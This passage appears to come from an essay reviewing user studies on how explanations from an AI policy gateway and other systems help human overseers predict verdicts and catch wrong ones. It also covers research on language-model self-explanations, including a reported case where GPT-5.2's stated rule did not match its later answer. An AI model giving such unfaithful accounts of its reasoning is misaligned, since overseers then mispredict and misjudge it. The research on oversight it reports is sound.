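> The gateway blocked this request because company policy forbids sending credentials outside the company. The payload includes a .pem file, which the policy treats as a private key, and the server belongs to a supplier.

This explanation is longer than {.pem file, supplier's server}, but an overseer can check each step. She may know, for example, that this particular .pem file contains only a public certificate.

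### What extra length costs

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how much longer people take to read longer explanations. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed the practice questions. Each participant saw facts about an alien, a list of rules, and a recommended meal or medicine, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

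| Change to the rules | Effect on time, meals | Effect on time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 seconds longer | 3.3 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | 8.4 seconds longer | 4.6 seconds longer |
| Writing a concept out in full instead of defining it on a separate line | 15.3 seconds shorter | 11.8 seconds shorter |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds nearly half a minute. An overseer who reviews 200 blocks a day would spend about an hour and a half longer on them. Accuracy fell only slightly as explanations got longer and rose only slightly with more new concepts, and only some of these trends were statistically significant. Participants may have kept their accuracy up by taking more time, which an overseer with a long queue can't always do.

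Showing intermediate steps is different from introducing new concepts, which burdened readers in this experiment. Each new concept was an arbitrary definition, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news, and readers had to look it up before they could continue. An intermediate step can use a word the overseer already uses, such as "credentials". Psychologists have long held that people remember more when they can group items into familiar units, so "credentials leaving the company" may be easier to handle than the file type and server address behind it. An invented category such as "class 2 payload" gives the overseer something else to learn.

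In 2019, Isaac Lage and several of the same researchers extended the experiment from one task to three. They again found that some kinds of complexity affected people's performance much more than others.

*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a more recent test of length alone. Participants read explanations of why a program had scheduled two meetings at certain times, each citing the preferences of two, three or four people. Of the 64 participants who compared two preferences with three, 41 found the shorter explanation easier to understand, as did 51 of the 63 who compared two with four. Most participants also said they would be more likely to give the shorter one to other people. The researchers had predicted that people would understand shorter explanations better, but both questions asked for opinions, so the answers don't show whether they did.

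Completeness matters as well as ease. In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") of a recommendation system's explanations. According to Narayanan and colleagues, this qualitative study found that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of the system. A single minimal sufficient explanation is perfectly sound but can be very incomplete, since it covers only one of the routes to a verdict. Someone who checks individual blocks all day may still be better off with the short version, but someone learning how the gateway works needs more.

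### Telling people what they don't already know

All these studies gave every reader the same explanation in a given format. Researchers in automated planning, in which a program chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, instead tailored the explanation to the listener. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a plan puzzles people when their beliefs about the situation differ from the planner's. In *model reconciliation*, the explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's beliefs, chosen so that the plan is right according to the corrected beliefs.

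Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to carry a block to another room. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know that the robot could topple with its arm out will think that tucking the arm is a waste of time. The robot's model differs from hers in three ways: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. She needs only the first correction to see that the plan is the best one available. They call this a *minimally complete explanation*, the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the listener's updated model.

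Further true information can undo such an explanation. Suppose she later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. She would then think the plan fails, because she knows of no step that lowers the torso. The robot could prevent this by telling her at the start that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. An explanation that no later correction can overturn is called *monotonic*, and it is often longer. A sufficient set of facts about a case is automatically stable in this way, because adding facts never breaks the guarantee.

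In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh restate the idea in logic, so that it applies to verdicts as well as plans. Let S be what the system knows and H what the human knows, where S entails the verdict and H doesn't. The program looks for the fewest statements to add to H so that H also entails the verdict. If H contradicts S, the program first removes a minimal set of the human's conflicting beliefs. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) includes these removals in the explanation, which then consists of one set of statements to add and another to give up. For example, an overseer who believes that suppliers' servers are internal has to give up that belief.

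For the original blocked request, the smallest addition depends on the overseer. The gateway has two conditions for blocking a request, called here the credentials rule and the personal-data rule.

| What the overseer already knows | The least she needs to be told |
|---|---|
| Both rules and the destination | The payload contains credentials |
| All four facts about the request, but neither rule | Either one of the rules |
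| The personal-data rule, the personal data and the destination | The agent has no elevated authorisation |
| Nothing about the request or the rules | The credentials rule, the credentials and the destination |

An overseer needs whichever facts or rules she doesn't already know. The third row shows that the smallest sufficient explanation can take more explaining than a longer one. The overseer in that row would have to learn about the credentials and the credentials rule to understand the block through {credentials, external destination}. She needs only one new fact to understand it through the three-fact explanation, but she still won't know about the credentials, so she also needs the warning that another reason exists.

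### Tests of model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea with maps of a building after a disaster (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 2018). In the first study, participants played a robot explaining its route to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve of the 22 participants only had to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections. So people can produce minimal explanations, but these participants mostly did so only when told to be brief. Many also added comments in their own words, and some compared the route with alternatives.

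In the second study, 27 people played the teammate and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation were right in the large majority of cases, but the researchers didn't compare them with people who had to judge the same routes without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. When the route was already the best on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. A program that compares only beliefs would have classified these people as needing no explanation.

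The reason may be that model reconciliation, like a sufficient set, leaves the listener to work out the inference. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the human can plan as well as the machine and will therefore see that the plan is best once her beliefs are right. But people may have the right map and still be unsure which route is shortest. An overseer who has just learned the missing rule may also need to see the steps from that rule to the block.

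Tailoring also requires knowing what the listener believes. *Not all users are the same* (2021) describes a study with a simulated rescue robot in which explanations fitted to a type of user did better on every measure than explanations meant to suit all types. But the researchers assigned each participant a type, and nobody does that for a company's overseers. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) criticises the common assumption that the robot already knows the human's mental model, because people can't be expected to describe everything they believe. It proposes an alternative that doesn't need an explicit model of the human. At the gateway, the company could record which rules an overseer learned in training and let her ask for any rule she doesn't recognise.

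Even a perfectly chosen correction may not have the intended effect. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) gave people statements such as "if people are worried, they find it difficult to concentrate" and "Alice was worried", then told them that Alice had no difficulty concentrating. The smallest change, by the researchers' definition, is to give up the belief that Alice was worried. When 62 people explained such conflicts themselves, 83% of the explanations the researchers could classify challenged a general rule instead. In a second study, 60 people received an explanation, for example that people with good coping strategies can still concentrate, and 92% of the classifiable responses made more than the smallest change.

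The second result partly reflects the study's design, because the explanations described exceptions to the general rule and the researchers told participants that the explanations came from a trustworthy source. Still, an overseer could change her beliefs more than the designer intended. Suppose she thinks the gateway blocks every request that sends personal data to an external destination, and then sees one pass. If she learns that the agent had elevated authorisation, she should add one exception to her rule, but she might instead conclude that authorised agents can send anything, including credentials.

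## Test whether people can predict the system from its explanations

A designer can find out what an overseer has concluded from an explanation by asking her what the gateway will do with other requests. If she has wrongly inferred that authorised agents can send credentials anywhere, her answers will show it. Researchers call a system *simulatable* if people can predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two versions of this test, both taken from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In *forward simulation*, people study some explained cases and then predict the verdicts on new ones. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case with its verdict and explanation, then predict the verdict on an altered version.

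In principle, a sufficient set lets its reader predict with certainty every case that shares its facts, and leaves all other cases open. After reading {credentials, external destination}, an overseer might have to predict the verdicts on these requests:

| New request | Does the pair settle it? | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials to an external destination, from an authorised agent | Yes | Blocks |
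| Personal data but no credentials to an external destination, without authorisation | No | Blocks |
| The same, with authorisation | No | Passes |
| Credentials to an internal service | No | Passes |

If she relied on the explanation alone, she would answer "block" to the first and "I can't tell" to the rest. If she had to answer and guessed "pass" whenever the pair didn't apply, she would get 15 of the 16 possible requests right. With the three-fact explanation, the same strategy would get 13, and someone with no explanation who always answered "pass" would get 11. But if every test request resembled the second row, she would get none right using the pair. A score therefore means little unless we know which cases the test included and whether people could decline to answer.

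### When people may decline to answer

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) let people decline to predict. They compared rules produced by their sampling method with explanations from LIME, an earlier method that approximates the system near one case by a weighted sum of features and lists those with the largest weights. When a rule holds, the system's verdict should stay the same in at least 95% of random variations of the case.

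The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They looked at ten of a system's verdicts without explanations, then predicted its verdicts on ten new cases. They predicted again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to predict only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". One system predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether a released prisoner will be arrested again.

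| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct when answered | Re-arrest: answered | Re-arrest: correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| One from LIME | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| Two from LIME | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

Multiplying the two figures for each system gives roughly the share of cases that people predicted both confidently and correctly. For income, this was about 44% without explanations and 43% after one anchor. The anchor didn't add correct predictions, but it removed the wrong ones, which had made up about 36% of cases. For re-arrest, correct predictions fell from about 53% to 24%, and wrong ones fell from about 11% to less than 1%. So the students mainly learned to recognize when they couldn't predict the system. That helps an overseer who can investigate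 doubtful cases more than one who has to plan tomorrow's transfers.

The students also worked faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 30 seconds without explanations. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors to LIME.

A single anchor often covers few cases. When Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied each rule exactly, the average rule covered between 1% and 29% of the test cases, depending on the data and the model. In one example, a system was only 57% confident that a man earned more than $50,000, and the anchor listed nine of his twelve recorded characteristics, a combination few other people would share. Coverage improved greatly when a program chose which explanations to show, and ten rules could then cover about half the cases. A designer training overseers to predict the gateway should likewise choose explanations that together cover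 as many requests as possible, instead of explaining whichever requests the gateway blocked most recently.

### When everyone has to answer

Hase and Bansal made people predict every case, so that a narrow explanation couldn't score well just because its readers declined to answer. They also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts by the system, since otherwise people could do well by working out the right answer and assuming the system would agree. Each of their 32 undergraduates made predictions without explanations, then repeated them with explanations from one of five methods. The systems judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people had high incomes.

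Anchors raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in forward simulation and 5.7 in counterfactual simulation. The margins of error were about 10 and 8 points, so either result could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. The only clear gains were about 11 points from LIME on the income data and about 10 points in counterfactual simulation from a method that shows the stored example most similar to the case.

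One review shows why a sufficient set may not help people predict the system. The system judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced it with "teary" and changed two other words, and the system judged it negative. The anchor gave no basis for predicting this, because it applied only to reviews that contain "bittersweet". None of the methods helped with this review, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right. Similarly, {credentials, external destination} gives the gateway's overseer no basis for predicting the verdict if the sender removes the credentials. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would have to distinguish the factors that are sufficient for a verdict from those that are necessary.

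The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A sufficient set gives its reader no basis for predicting the system in cases the set doesn't cover. She can keep her precision by declining to answer in those cases, but she has to guess if the test doesn't allow that.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in how accurately people predicted the system, so the ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations helped. Much of the evidence on how long explanations should be consists of such opinions, and a designer who relies on it should add a prediction test.

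Neither study tested formally minimal sets. Anchors can have exceptions, and the search that finds an anchor doesn't prove that every fact in it is needed. Khan and colleagues showed students explanations that were provably sufficient and as short as possible, but they collected opinions and didn't ask the students to predict the system's recommendations. The results for Anchors are therefore indirect evidence. A formal guarantee would remove the rare exceptions, but it would tend to make the explanation longer, so it would cover even fewer cases.

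### Showing the whole rule

A reader who saw the gateway's whole rule could in principle predict how it would handle all sixteen requests. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on what people do with a fully visible rule. The system estimated New York apartment prices by multiplying each feature by a fixed amount and adding up the results. It appeared to use either two features or eight, with the amounts either shown or hidden. The researchers kept the system's estimates the same, so only the presentation differed.

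In the first experiment, participants guessed the system's estimate for ordinary apartments before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature rule were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 and $239,000 for the two groups who saw no rule. Those who saw the eight-feature rule did worse than both, with an average error of $261,000.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The system badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants gave their own estimates after seeing the system's, and those who could see the rule stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite. They found the same effect in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the system.

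They suspected that the figures on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, the effect returned, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. An overseer who can predict the gateway perfectly may therefore still miss its mistakes. A note such as "this file is in a test folder" might help her more than another look at the rule.

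### Reading in what the explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people about the limits of explanations as well as their content. The systems estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four types of explanation:

- the complete model, as a decision tree or an equation;
- a chart of how the verdict changes as two features vary;
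- a counterfactual, which gives a small change that would alter the verdict;
- a ranking of features by their overall importance to the model.

The explanations tested did not include minimal sufficient sets. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that the explanation settled and one that it didn't. For example, the ranking showed that glucose mattered most to the model overall, but not whether higher glucose raised or lowered the predicted risk.

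When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants were right with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. When it did not, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, while picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of each participant's eight questions, but people chose it less than twice on average.

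People understood the chart and the ranking best, but also overinterpreted them most. With the ranking and the complete model, people who inferred information that the explanation didn't contain were more confident than people who noticed it was missing.

Xuan and colleagues found that people often took the features in a counterfactual or a chart to be the most important ones, although neither explanation compared them with the rest. A reader of a minimal sufficient explanation could easily make a similar mistake and assume that uncited facts don't matter. The assumption is tempting because it is partly true. If a request carries credentials to an external destination, personal data doesn't change the gateway's verdict, but it can decide the verdict when the credentials are absent. And when a case has several sufficient sets, the uncited facts may include a complete second reason for the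 block.

A designer could try to prevent this by stating the explanation's scope: "This explanation covers requests that send credentials outside the company. If you remove the credentials, the gateway may still block the request because of the personal data." Nobody in Xuan and colleagues' study saw a sufficient set, so a prediction test should check whether overseers make the mistake and whether stating the scope corrects it. The test should include requests where only a cited fact changes, where only an uncited fact changes, and where both change.

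### Pairing explanations that correct each other

A designer can't list everything an explanation leaves out when a system has hundreds of features. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes adding a second explanation, chosen to correct the mistake people are most likely to make with the first. The second should add new information and may give a broader or more detailed view. It should overlap with the first only enough for readers to connect the two.

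Suppose a patient learns that cholesterol contributes most to her predicted risk of a heart attack. She may conclude that she only has to lower her cholesterol. A counterfactual might show that somewhat lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. If she saw only the counterfactual, she could think that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the contributions show that cholesterol does.

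Their framework advises against pairing decision rules with counterfactuals, on the grounds that both describe the feature values that determine the verdict and so largely repeat each other. That advice is wrong for a single minimal sufficient explanation, because a contrastive explanation also reflects the sufficient sets that the overseer hasn't seen. For the blocked request, an overseer who had seen only the sufficient explanation {credentials, external destination} would learn from the contrastive explanation {credentials, personal data} that removing the credentials isn't enough.

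The 2025 paper leaves user studies to future work, so only argument supports pairing so far. Hase and Bansal's results are also a reason for caution. They tested a combination of four kinds of explanation, including anchors and changes that would reverse the verdict. People rated the combination among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy. Xuan and colleagues would probably reply that those four weren't chosen to correct one another, which is fair, but a designer should still test a particular pair before adopting it.

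### Language models that explain themselves

Researchers now apply the prediction test to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If this explanation is accurate, an overseer can use it to find both the harmless requests that the model will refuse and the harmful ones that it will answer. She can find the harmful ones because the explanation includes "only if". A sufficient set would let her predict that the model will refuse prompts containing the word, but not what it will do with other prompts.

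Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

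(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% gains 4 of a possible 20 points, so it scores 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those from other models that gave the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models lack.

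However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it wouldn't take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation read like a general rule, so anyone who believed it would have mispredicted the second answer.

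Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, averaged over the explanations of three models. A model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, so language models are a poor substitute for human participants.

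The participants' comments show that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and worse when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question. One person had read that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than some other jobs, and took this as a reason to expect GPT-4 to call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth note that such details led some people to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one.

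Looking inside the model has not yet solved the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

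They then asked an AI predictor whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with three tools that read a model's internal activity than it did with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

Training worked better. Models that practised predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. The gateway's overseer could do the same with a test copy. A prediction test is still worth running because it shows whether she knows which change to try.

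## Test whether explanations help people catch wrong verdicts

An overseer who can predict the gateway's verdicts may still not notice when one is wrong, just as people who could see a price model's whole rule stayed close to its inflated estimate. If the overseer's job is to judge verdicts, the designer has to test that directly by giving people verdicts already known to be right or wrong, with and without explanations, and counting how many wrong ones they overturn and how many right ones they uphold.

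### Count right and wrong verdicts separately

Suppose the gateway blocks 100 requests, 90 of them correctly. One group of overseers reviews the blocks without explanations, and a similar group reviews them with explanations. The last column shows the results if someone upheld every block without reading anything.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Upholding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
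| Right blocks upheld, of 90 | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| Wrong blocks overturned, of 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Decisions that agree with the gateway | 85 | 96 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 90 | 90 |

Overseers who saw the explanations missed eight of the ten wrong blocks, while the other group missed five. Their overall accuracy was still higher, at 90% compared with 85%, but only because they agreed more often with a system that is usually right. They were no more accurate than someone who upheld everything.

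Researchers usually measure overreliance by the share of wrong verdicts that people accept, which here rose from 50% to 80%. Underreliance, or rejecting correct verdicts, fell from 11% to 2%. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling of trust. To save time, people may accept a verdict they don't trust, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace counting the wrong verdicts they accept.

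Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading each decision by its outcome. If an AI system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, the person is wise to follow the system even when it errs. They prefer to ask whether people relied on whichever party was more likely to be right. That is a fairer way to judge a person, but a company employs overseers to find the system's errors, and only counting the wrong verdicts they catch shows whether they do.

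An overseer may also notice that a verdict is wrong without knowing the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether a system has named the right one of 1,000 categories. The system is right 10% of the time. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both accept the system's answer exactly when it is right, yet Blake is still wrong 45% of the time. At a gateway that can only block or pass, rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right one. With more than two possible verdicts, a designer should also count correct final decisions.

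### How explanations can hide errors

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from a system that was right 87% of the time. Anything that made them agree with the system more often would have raised their accuracy.

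Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the 1,626 participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

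People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, better than the AI alone (84%) or people without help (82%). People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing the confidence in any of the three tasks.

The averages hid two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by five percentage points. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught people to rely on the AI less. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, but an overseer at the gateway may never find out that a block she upheld was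 wrong.

When the AI's confidence was low, some participants also saw the words that pointed to the opposite answer. They agreed with the AI less on those answers, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. A minimal sufficient explanation resembles the one-sided version, because it cites only facts that guarantee the verdict.

### Make the answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve individual decisions only if they let people verify the answer. They compare 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, and the explanation plausibly helped. All five explanations made the answer easier to verify, for example by quoting a trustworthy source that contained it, and none of the other 24 did. The pattern is striking, but the results were already available when Fok and Weld judged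 which explanations made answers easier to verify.

Their main illustration is a maze. Finding a way through can take a long time, but anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it reaches the exit. If the path runs into a wall, though, there may still be another way out. Checking {credentials, external destination} has the same limitation. Finding a live password confirms that reason for the block, but finding a dummy key doesn't show that the block is wrong.

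Fok and Weld add a harder version of the maze, in which the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest path. A person can check the AI's answer by comparing the shortest paths to all three exits, but not from the path to its chosen exit alone. Similarly, an overseer who wants to release a blocked request needs to see every sufficient reason for the block.

Many decisions don't allow this kind of check. For example, nobody can verify today whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most explanations in the experiments showed which features influenced the AI. People can find such features plausible when the answer is wrong, and they may also reject a right answer because the reasons look odd.

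In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the role of effort in five studies using mazes, with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

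The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that checking the path instead of solving the maze saves people little effort in a small maze but a lot in a large one. Overreliance also fell more when the explanation was easier to check. A highlighted line takes less effort to follow than directions such as "left, up, right, up". Higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance too.

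This is the most encouraging result for minimal sufficient explanations, because a highlighted path is close to being one. A legal path from the entrance guarantees that the exit is right, and removing any step breaks the guarantee. Vasconcelos and colleagues define an explanation much as Hempel did, as premises from which the answer follows. But their participants could see the walls, and every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path, whereas a wrong block at the gateway may come with an explanation in which every fact is true.

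### Evidence without a conclusion

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how much of an AI system's work people should see when they check facts. They used 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. Trained raters had already established which were accurate. A second AI system, the fact-checker, searched the web for evidence on each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

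Over the whole set, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and the majority vote when it wasn't gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

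Jain and colleagues then asked which kind of help would improve people's judgment of the difficult sentences. They compared ten conditions with separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the fact-checker. Eight saw different selections from its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw a "debate", in which one complete fact-check argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. For the 280 sentences, five of the conditions turned out as follows:

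| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the fact-checker was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

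(One chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the other figures. The "about 45%" is a calculation from the other two figures in its row and the fact-checker's accuracy.)

Quotations without reasoning or a verdict were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The display with reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the fact-checker was right, but the harm it did when the fact-checker was wrong cancelled most of that benefit. Adding the fact-checker's confidence didn't prevent this. Showing only the verdict and confidence also made people significantly worse at judging sentences the fact-checker had got wrong.

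The advantage of quotations is less certain than the harm from the fuller displays. Quotations did significantly better than debate, a verdict with its confidence, and no help, but not significantly better than the other displays. The comparison with no help had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest evidence when nine forms of help were tested.

In a larger follow-up with 264 people, the combined accuracy of the fact-checker and the people rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the people saw quotations. Some of them may have taken part in the earlier experiments, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

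By the time Jain and colleagues ran a third round with the same pool of raters, practice had raised accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer gave raters a significant advantage, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than no help. A company that tests its explanations on new overseers should therefore repeat the test after a few months.

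Jain and colleagues doubled some people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. This result differs from those of the maze studies, perhaps because a motivated person can always trace a path through a maze but can't always tell which of two websites to believe.

### What this means for premises at the gateway

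The fact-checking study suggests that a designer could show an overseer the premises and let her reach the conclusion herself. For the blocked request, she would see the name of the company that owns the server and the line of the payload that contains the key before she sees any verdict or argument.

However, none of the ten conditions used a minimal sufficient explanation. The quotations didn't have to guarantee a verdict, some may have been unnecessary, and they could support either verdict. A minimal sufficient explanation contains only facts that support the verdict reached, so it may push the overseer towards that verdict even if the screen doesn't show the verdict. To reproduce the study's successful condition, a designer would also have to include evidence against the block, such as a file name that suggests test data.

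Hiding the verdict is also pointless if the overseer sees only blocked requests, because she already knows what the gateway decided. The designer could mix in requests that the gateway passed, or ask her for a decision before revealing the gateway's.

### When people can open the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people can read the evidence alongside an explanation. Each of the 208 participants saw eight factual claims, along with a language model's verdict on each claim and its confidence in that verdict. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of how certain the model was, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the confidence. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had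 based each verdict.

| Group | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Rated the explanation's usefulness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 5.12 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 4.98 |
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 4.70 |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not significant. People rated explanations of the verdict significantly more useful than the restatement, although these explanations had not measurably helped them reject wrong verdicts. Sun (2026), one of the researchers, reports the results again in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and distinguishes between plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). A designer who relied on the ratings in this experiment would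 have been measuring something closer to plausibility than to utility.

Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues think showing the documents in the same window made the difference. Among participants who saw only the restatement, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the certainty. So participants partly relied on explanations in place of the documents, which saves time when the explanation is accurate but is risky when it isn't.

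Since everyone could open the documents, the study can't show how much the documents improved decisions. Warren and colleagues had left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. An overseer might likewise trust a detector too readily because it reports a "98.7% match".

### Why better models can make errors harder to catch

Language models usually supply their own reasons for their answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of whether those reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether people judge it correctly without the reasons. The score is the average, over the four groups, of how often people judge the answer correctly once they see the reasons.

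For the 100 blocked requests, the calculation could look like this:

| Block | Judgment without the explanation | Number of blocks | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 80 | 80 (100%) |
| Right | Incorrect | 10 | 8 (80%) |
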